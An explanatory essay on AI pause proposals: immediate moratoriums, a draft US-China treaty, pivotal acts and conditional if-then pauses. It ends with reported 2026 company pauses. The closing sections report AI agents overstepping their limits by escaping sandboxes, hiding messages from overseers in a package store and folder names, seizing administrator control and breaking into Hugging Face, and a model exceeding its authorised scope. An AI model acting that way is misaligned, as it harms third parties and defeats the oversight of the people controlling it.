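# Pausing AI Development Now or Intervening Later

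## The question and the terms it needs

People who fear that artificial intelligence could escape human control disagree about when to act. Some want to stop particular kinds of AI research now. Others expect the important step to come later, when AI systems are stronger and the danger is clearer, or when a strong system can do part of the work. Two well-known texts represent the opposite ends of this disagreement.

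*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on every laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of AI catastrophe, argued that whoever first builds a powerful enough AI must use it to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) His usual example is "burn all GPUs", which means destroying the chips that companies use to train AI. He says he does not advocate this and uses it to show roughly how much power such an act would take.

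The petition for a moratorium and the thought experiment about chip-destroying nanomachines both aim at a world in which nobody trains a dangerous AI, and both interfere with training to get there. The question is whether they differ in kind or only in date. If they differ only in date, anyone who finds the moratorium reasonable and the nanomachines monstrous needs to explain what changes between now and then. If they differ in kind, it should be possible to say where the line between them is.

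### Superintelligence, alignment and compute

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. No existing system does this. Yudkowsky expects one because he thinks human ability sets no natural ceiling. His example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and passed all accumulated human knowledge of the game after about a day. Go is a narrow task with clear rules, so the example shows that a machine can surpass people quickly, but not how soon one will do so at nearly all intellectual work.

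Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, developers reward a system for results that score well. If the score misses part of what they wanted, the system can score well and still behave in ways nobody asked for. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026) describes this gap as central to alignment. Yudkowsky would accept much less than perfect alignment. He would settle for a powerful system that carried out its decisive task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that.

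Compute is the processing that goes into training or running an AI. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The size of a training run, in FLOP, is the speed each chip sustains multiplied by the number of chips and the seconds they spend working. Several governments already place legal requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of compute, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

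Compute appeals to anyone who wants to stop AI development because so few firms supply it. TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly every leading AI chip, whichever company designed it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory that the chips need. All four companies depend on special machinery, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most complex of these machines, which etches features smaller than a virus onto silicon.

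The finished chips are hard to hide in bulk. A frontier project, meaning one among the most advanced of its time, uses tens to hundreds of thousands of them. Each draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a hundred thousand need about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling. They sit in data centres that researchers can find from satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI's database of *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

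Controls on physical hardware can therefore help enforce a halt to large training runs, but imperfectly. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had evaded American export controls to bring into China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Better algorithms, which need no factory, also keep reducing the compute required for a given capability.

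### The shared premise

People who want a pause now and people who expect a decisive intervention later mostly start from the shared beliefs that making powerful AI safe takes time and that one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states the need for time most plainly in an essay that gives only his own views. Developers build AI in stages, and he argues that if at any stage they lack the time to make sure the next systems will not destroy humanity, they fail and humanity dies. He expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research before long and thinks this helps a great deal, but how much time those systems have still matters. Yudkowsky's version is harsher. He argues that scientists can usually retry without limit, but a misaligned system strong enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to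 try again, so alignment has to work on the "first critical try".

In discussing careless developers, Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too, and that the resources required keep falling. He does not derive these figures, which are best read as an illustration, and his conclusion does not depend on them. He concludes that if all powerful actors hold back, they postpone the deadline, and that removing it would require progress in both hardware and software to stop worldwide.

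Carlsmith has a simple model of how one country's choice depends on another's. Suppose a country believes that the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is going to rush, the country should probably rush too, because 50% is lower than 60% and it also prefers a world that it leads. If the rival will hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so the country has good reason to hold back as well. Each side does best by matching the other, which leaves room for agreement. But a rival that thinks the danger is imaginary may rush whatever anyone else does, which again leaves the first country to choose between a 50% and a 60% risk of extinction.

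Such rivals exist. In 2022 Yudkowsky named Facebook AI Research as a large laboratory whose leaders vocally disdained all talk of AGI safety, though this is an opponent's description. Carlsmith describes people who consider the idea of losing control of superintelligent AI silly, speculative or extremely unlikely, and so consider costly efforts to prevent it silly too. He sets their objection aside without trying to refute it.

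A milder dissent accepts the danger but doubts that there is a single fatal race that somebody must end. In the discussion under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), a post about the vocabulary of this debate, one commenter expects developers to care more about alignment as systems grow stronger, partly because aligned systems perform better. The commenter does not claim that developers' own incentives will be sufficient, and compares AI with a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence. The comparison is fair for accidents that a plant can survive, but Yudkowsky denies that AI accidents will be of that kind.

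Someone who rejects the premise outright has no reason to care about the timing. To them, a moratorium and a chip-destroying machine are both expensive answers to a problem that does not exist. The debate over whether to act now or later is therefore largely among people who accept the premise.

### Five kinds of proposal

A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to specified AI training or research for a set or open-ended time. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter is an example.

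A conditional pause is a commitment to stop only if a stated trigger is observed, such as a test result or an incident. A company might promise to halt training as soon as a model under test breaks into a well-defended computer network unaided. The company must make the promise before the trigger occurs; stopping after an accident without having made one is a pause, but not a conditional pause. Thresholds that could serve as triggers already exist. OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities include a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model might meet it.

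Carlsmith uses the term "capability restraint" for slowing or stopping gains in AI capability for the sake of safety, which covers both kinds of pause. He prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of development to one long stop after which everyone assumes the problem is solved.

A pivotal act is one large action by a single actor, usually imagined as using advanced AI, that ends the danger of others building catastrophic AI. Destroying all the GPUs would be one. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects that people stretch the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A reply in the same discussion allows that a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for turning those years into lasting safety, or can last as long as the alignment work requires. This matters for whether pausing now and intervening later differ in kind or only in date. A moratorium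 with a good enough plan would meet the same condition, but it would still differ from a pivotal act in how many people had to agree to it.

A pivotal process is a change of course that many institutions bring about by each doing part of it. The term comes from Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). His example is an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses and physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it all on its own, and a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the parts, even if the machinery were identical.

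A defensive measure makes the world harder to harm with AI without stopping AI development. Critch's more secure internet would be an example if nobody built the pulse emitters. An AI that tried to take over other people's computers could break into fewer of them, and laboratories would keep training AI.

### Six features of a proposal

Names like these can make a plan sound gentler than it is. Yudkowsky replied to Critch in the comments by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence countries would face if they refused. He wrote that nobody can tell whether a proposal is less frightening until it is less vague. His demand for detail is reasonable, and it applies to moratoriums as much as to electromagnetic pulses.

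Six questions cover most of what a vague proposal leaves out: who acts, on what authority, by what means, when, whether the plan needs AI that does not yet exist, and how it ends. The answers for the two opening cases follow.

| Feature | The 2023 open letter | Destroying the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | All AI laboratories; governments if the laboratories do not act quickly | One actor with a sufficiently powerful AI |
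| Authority | The laboratories' own consent, or a government moratorium | None; on Critch's account the act would violate property law and state borders |
| Means | A public and verifiable stop to the largest training runs | Nanomachines that hunt down GPUs |
| When | At once | Later, while few actors or only one have AGI |
| Needs AI that does not yet exist | No | Yes |
| How it ends | After six months or more, which the laboratories spend on shared safety rules | Yudkowsky states no end |

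The answers differ in every row, but this settles less than it seems to, because the two cases are opposite extremes and other cases could combine their features. For example, the great powers could agree by treaty, ten years from now, to stop large training runs and to bomb any data centre that breaks the rule. The treaty would come late, like the pivotal act, and its means would be violent. But it would rest on the authority of states, like a government moratorium, and would need no new AI. Anyone drawing a principled line between acting now and intervening later would have to explain which side this treaty falls on and why.

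Relying on AI that nobody has built yet carries its own risk, because its users must be able to trust it. Yudkowsky concedes that the system in his own example, which could destroy every GPU, would be working in a dangerous domain at a dangerous level of capability. If its alignment failed, it would cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. A moratorium does not depend on such a system, but it needs the cooperation of a great many people.

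Proposals tend to give the least detail about how a pause would end. The 2023 letter sets a minimum length and describes work to do in the meantime, but it gives no test for when training may safely resume. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence would keep the prohibition in place until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. It does not specify who decides whether these conditions have been met.

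### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI companies have begun to pause training on their own, and so far each has decided for itself when to stop and restart. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI halted frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in. OpenAI paused again in September, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to training its next flagship model and called for federal law to govern the pace of development, and that hours later OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass people. Exame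 reported that staff at both companies are discussing options that include ending the training of even more advanced models.

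## Pauses proposed for now

Unlike the companies' own pauses of 2026, the best-known proposals for an immediate halt would set the same terms for everyone, though some ask for far more than others. The mildest, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, asked for a six-month pause. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a TIME article from the same month, Yudkowsky (2023) called such a pause better than none but declined to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In October 2025 the institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025),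 a draft treaty of fifteen articles for the United States and China to lead.

| | Future of Life Institute letter | Yudkowsky's TIME article | Future of Life Institute Statement | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All large training runs and large GPU clusters | Development of superintelligence | Training above a fixed amount of compute; research that leads towards superintelligence |
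| What may continue | Other AI research; products already on sale | Training below a ceiling that falls over the years | Unstated | Existing models, small training runs, specialised AI |
| Whom it binds | All AI laboratories | Every country, including its armed forces | Unstated | Member states, with pressure and force against others |
| Enforcement | A government moratorium if laboratories do not act | Chip tracking, treaties, airstrikes | Unstated | Inspections, sanctions, force as a last resort |
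| How long | At least six months | Indefinitely | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | No end date; potentially decades |

### The letter, the TIME article and the Statement

The Future of Life Institute asked for less in 2023 than many people assumed. Its staff explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause would affect only the few developers able to train a model larger than GPT-4. They answered the complaint that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means by saying that training compute is a good proxy and that a pause could apply above some threshold. The letter also called on governments to create new AI regulators, track large pools of compute and establish liability for harm. The staff conceded that this work would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would channel the political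 will to start it.

Their precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. The comparison makes the letter's proposed pause look easier than it would have been, because the biologists stopped work that worried them, while the proposed pause required rival companies to stop together, including any that were not worried.

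Yudkowsky objected mainly that the pause was too short. More than 60 years had passed between the first proposals for artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium. Governments would cap the compute that anyone could use in a training run and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. He was open to exempting systems trained only to solve problems in biology, but would have dropped the exemption at once if it complicated matters.

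Under Yudkowsky's moratorium, states would track every GPU sold and use force as a last resort. If they learned that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that made large training runs less likely. He did not propose using nuclear weapons, but he ranked preventing an AI catastrophe above preventing nuclear war.

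Only someone who shares his estimate of the danger has reason to accept that ranking. One commenter on a forum post quoting the article put the risk of ruin at about 1% and called the proposals deranged at that level, but compelling at 50%. Another replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, which would justify several decades of safety research. A third argued that if only superintelligence can defeat ageing, a 30-year ban would lead to between 1.9 and 3.8 billion deaths. The first two disagree mostly about what a 1% risk justifies, and the third relies on a medical forecast that nobody can check.

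The Statement on Superintelligence avoids these disputes by not specifying how its proposed prohibition would work. The Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 signatories for it, compared with 31,810 for the 2023 letter. The statement's signatories did not endorse airstrikes, inspections or any other means of enforcing a prohibition, so the larger number is weak evidence that they would support a particular treaty. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to show how such a prohibition could work in practice.

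### The draft treaty step by step

Under the draft, the United States and China form an Executive Council that decides only by consensus. A technical body beneath it coordinates inspections and keeps the rules up to date. In an emergency, the technical body's director can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

The treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must open its code and data to inspectors beforehand and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and agree in writing before training starts. Anyone may train below 10²² FLOP without permission. The technical body can grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

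Developers had already passed the upper limit when Scher and colleagues proposed it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Anyone can download many of these models, and no treaty can recall them. The draft treaty instead limits further training of old models to 10²³ FLOP, so that people could keep using them but not change them much. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a system's abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training it.

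Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each member must locate every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, move it into a declared facility and submit a register of its chips. It must then update the register every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners keep their chips and may run existing models on them under monitoring.

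The 16-chip limit on undeclared clusters fits the training limits. Scher and colleagues' assumptions imply that each chip sustains about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. An undeclared cluster just under the size limit could therefore reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in roughly a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where training is forbidden.

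All these numbers hold only if algorithms don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit, would fall below the limit in a little over two years. A single advance can also cut the compute needed sharply. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced it sevenfold on its own.

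The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, enable training across scattered sites outside the monitored facilities, or improve AI chips. The technical body would classify each restricted topic as either controlled, meaning researchers could continue under supervision, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

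Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but say they see no alternative. They expect the burden to fall on a small group, since the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. But the ban on better chips would affect an industry with around a million employees, even if only a few thousand of them do the crucial research.

If a state refuses to join, members will by default not sell it AI chips or the machines that make them. If there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence anyway, members can impose sanctions and visa bans and appeal to the UN Security Council. They can then escalate to what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A state that takes such action must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and may not use the action to take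 territory or change a government. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed many Iranian uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

This proposal adds a procedure to the airstrike Yudkowsky proposed, but the procedure has gaps. Members promise not to treat a Protective Action as aggression, but states that haven't signed are not bound by that promise. A single member may strike on evidence it finds credible, and the council reviews the strike only afterwards. Because the council works by consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. If one of them cheated, the other would have to decide alone whether to attack.

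Any member may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. It also remains open to attack if it later moves towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers can fail. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions did not stop its weapons programme.

They also acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and that under a halt the United States would lose its lead in AI and everyone would lose some of the technology's benefits. They describe their numerical limits as best guesses. They believe the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but less so as AI changes. A new kind of AI that needed few chips would escape most of the controls. Existing systems good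 enough to do AI research themselves would also escape most of them, because the draft is designed to stop training, and controlling how people use a finished model would require more invasive rules. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing systems did not obviously pose this second problem, but that judgement will soon be out of date.

### The kinds of pause in the 2023 debate

Many of the objections to these proposals go back to 2023, when Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on pausing AI. The participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was and whether it would help. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised their positions in *Pause For Thought*.

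He defines a simple pause as a halt of fixed length, like the one the 2023 letter called for. The organisers found nobody to argue for it, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next large model anyway, so the pause might delay nothing. It could also create an overhang, because chips would keep improving while training was paused.

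A surgical pause halts development just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have the most advanced models to study, and ends before rivals catch up. The leading laboratory could do this alone, but it may not know when danger is close or how large its lead is.

David Manheim favoured a regulatory pause, which would last until governments set up an agency to vet new models much as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines. Alexander expected such an agency to be far too cautious, and he thought people who fear the end of the world should accept that. But such an agency would not help if an AI could deceive its examiners or do damage during testing. People who expect that want a total stop, which Rob Bensinger defended. Alexander thought a total stop might gain a few decades before ordinary computers became powerful enough to train dangerous systems.

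Yudkowsky's moratorium is clearly a total stop. The draft treaty is harder to classify because it stops the largest training runs but lets medium-sized ones proceed with a regulator's approval.

Alexander favoured short, carefully tailored pauses. He estimated about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world, but a more than 50% chance that without AI, humanity ends up dead or in steep decline within a century, mostly because of engineered pathogens. He did not derive either number. Anyone who accepts the second has a reason to worry about long pauses even if they work.

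### Belrose, Barnett and Brookings

Nora Belrose argued in the same debate that a pause would backfire. *Pause For Thought* quotes her at length, and much of her case concerns countries that do not take part. Their governments would court AI investment, and the least cautious researchers would go to work for them, perhaps remotely. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries would rent computers abroad. As the other countries caught up, the pausing countries would have to lift the pause in a hurry or consider war. Within the pausing countries, companies would find loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and safety researchers would wait for permits. Belrose also thought that alignment was going fairly well and that researchers needed advanced models to study, because earlier theorising without them had misled the field.

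Manheim replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short, citing the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. After another participant pressed him on the history of nuclear weapons, he conceded that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had argued. Others objected to Belrose's optimism about alignment, and the debate did not resolve this disagreement. They said that a system that behaves well towards the people who control it may still have different goals, so good behaviour is poor evidence of alignment.

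The draft treaty addresses several of Belrose's points. Members would monitor any chips that outsiders rent from them, and each government would answer for its part when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. These rules work only if nearly every country with chips joins. Belrose's argument is strong against a pause by one country. The institute's staff said in 2023 that six months was too short for others to catch up, but by 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with a paused United States in around six months. Her warning about war also applies to the treaty, because it authorises military strikes.

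Matthew Barnett worried that governments would never lift a pause. He cited bans on above-ground nuclear tests and some genetic engineering that were supposed to be temporary but became permanent. He thought an endless AI pause would either collapse, releasing years of delayed progress at once, or require increasingly harsh international pressure to maintain. Manheim doubted that a policy would last indefinitely once people agreed it had become irrelevant. Alexander thought voters would abandon a ban once it restricted their laptops, though he admitted that California's near-ban on new housing would have looked just as implausible a century ago.

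The draft treaty supports Barnett more than his critics. Relaxing its main provisions requires consensus in the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues present this rule as protection against short-term pressure, but it would also let either the United States or China keep the restrictions in force long after the other had decided the danger was over.

*The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, makes a legal and practical case against a moratorium by the US government alone. No federal or state body had clear authority to order one. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, exists to protect competition, and a moratorium would make competitors act together. If Congress passed a law, companies could argue that the First Amendment gives them a right to train on data they have lawfully collected, an argument the commentary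 calls good but untested. Enforcement would depend on companies certifying their own compliance. Without a whistleblower, violations would be nearly impossible to detect, because computing power, unlike uranium, is easy to obtain and has many harmless uses. As the six-month moratorium neared its end, people would argue about what to do next.

The proposed treaty has the stronger argument about detecting frontier training, which takes thousands of specialised chips from a handful of suppliers. Brookings is more accurate about small clusters, since Scher and colleagues themselves say that clusters of fewer than about 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

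Starting with a treaty also changes the question of authority, because Congress can pass laws to carry it out, as it did in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Free speech is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues modeled the research ban partly on the American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone produces it, and they note that the law's constitutionality remains unresolved. The Supreme Court might have ruled on it after a magazine set out to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case. The draft sets no end date, which avoids the quarrel over what happens after six months but is what Barnett feared.

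### How much of a pause happens now

Even if governments signed the draft treaty today, they would do most of the work later. The largest training runs would stop when it took effect, and the first chip registers would follow within four months. Officials would have to keep inspecting, approving and refusing for as long as the treaty lasted. They would also have to lower the limits if algorithms improved despite the research ban. Any airstrike would come even later, perhaps by decades, and governments that had no part in the negotiations might have to order it.

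Scher and colleagues also outline a six-stage path to the treaty, which they call hypothetical. The training ban begins only in the fourth stage. In the first, the United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and they begin tracking chips. In the second, they exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems and give notice of major training runs. In the third, they negotiate the limits and test ways to check compliance. Once the treaty is in force, researchers work on alignment and the other obstacles to safe superintelligence, which the world builds in the last stage.

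Both Yudkowsky's moratorium and the draft treaty therefore include a conditional intervention. States may attack only after they learn that someone is building a forbidden cluster or working towards superintelligence. The treaty requires "credible evidence" of this but does not define how strong the evidence must be.

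## Pauses that wait for a trigger

A conditional pause stops training only after a trigger occurs. Yudkowsky's moratorium and the draft treaty would stop training immediately and require evidence only before force is used.

### From threshold to restart

A pause that waits for a trigger has five steps. Someone sets a threshold, tests models against it, decides whether a model has crossed it, halts the work and later restarts it. OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 shows all five.

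The threshold was the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

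OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. During that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

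On 7 August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and 25 days later, on 1 September, it announced that Astra had. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level while it worked out further protections. OpenAI had already held back its largest reinforcement-learning run, but it restarted the run on 28 August, four days before the announcement.

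That order of events is odd but consistent with the policy, because the halt only has to last until the protections are ready. OpenAI therefore had to judge both how dangerous the model was and whether its own safeguards were good enough. Outsiders with access to Astra could repeat the capability tests, but they would find it much harder to check the judgement about safeguards, which depends on what the model will do in situations nobody has tried.

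### Where the idea came from

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined a series of safety levels, each with its own required protections, and Anthropic promised to pause training stronger models whenever it could not put the protections in place in time. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December.

A company that keeps such a promise stops alone while its rivals carry on. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett tried to solve this problem in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They all study the capability and resume work once they have adequate precautions. The arrangement could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor,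 or law. Alaga and Schuett thought antitrust law was a serious obstacle, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product. Brookings raised a similar concern about the six-month moratorium.

Holden Karnofsky gave the idea its usual name in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under an if-then commitment, the developer of a model with a certain dangerous capability must have certain protections in place, and must delay development or release if building them takes more time. One of his examples of such a capability is guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction.

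In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer, an AI policy publication, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The new condition could rule out most pauses, because a company in a close race would seldom have the lead that obliges it to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said later that year that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

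### What companies stopped in 2026

In the following months, both companies voluntarily paused more work than they had ever disclosed pausing before, though mostly for reasons their policies had not specified.

| When in 2026 | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | How long | What allowed a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Faulty training environments | Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement-learning environments | About a month | Repairs and a rebuilt review process |
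| July–August | Hugging Face attack; early evidence about Astra | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Until 28 August | The same | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Unstated | New safety and security requirements |
| July–August | Claude's break-ins during outside tests | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Briefly for internal tests; unstated for external ones | Real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes, rules for outside testers |
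| By 31 August | The same | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments | Several weeks; longer for some | Real-time monitoring; manual review for some |
| September | A research model reached the internet | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Security repairs; training without live internet |
| September | GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its authority in tests | OpenAI | The model's planned October release | Unstated | Unstated |
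| November | No incident | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety progress |

Most of these do not count as conditional pauses, because the companies had not promised them beforehand. OpenAI's hold on Astra comes closest, but it seems to have begun before the company concluded that Astra might be Critical. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause as already over, which would mean it began by 4 August. Fortune reported that OpenAI had told reporters its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. But two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused after the attack to harden its training infrastructure.

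Anthropic also evidently saw good reason to pause some training when its written rules did not require it to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company said on 14 August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed on 31 August that the company had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The company said it had wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to a statement reported in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

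OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause but did not say so until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and that it then repaired the weaknesses. It now trains frontier models offline, on stored copies of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not say what improvements would justify reconnecting the models. The training pause had an exit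 condition concrete enough for engineers to work towards, but the offline rule has none beyond what OpenAI later decides.

The shelved release had a clearer trigger. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's researchers had voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Customers were about to get the model, so outsiders can at least see whether the pause is still in force.

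They cannot do that with Anthropic's November delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. But it also points out that Anthropic had told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus is decent evidence that Anthropic postponed something, but it is no evidence that the delay was long enough.

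Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using newly trained AI to research future models, and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Safety and security research is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides which research qualifies.

### Six weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face attack

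Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in attacking software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some exercises were impossible, and the models searched for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the dates.

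The first signs came in May, when agents discovered they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages they all used. By 26 May some had exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed this at around the same time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. The staff on duty traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to stop.

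By 4 July the agents had put so much load on Artifactory that it failed. Responders found that the agents had gained administrator control. They took the system offline and closed the routes they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July. The repairs had cleared the agents' message board, but on 8 July the agents built another out of folder names and began using a new flaw to get out.

Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems by exploiting flaws in its software and using passwords and access tokens that people had left exposed online. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attacker had reached its data. The two companies compared stolen credentials only on 20 July, after another internal alarm, and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

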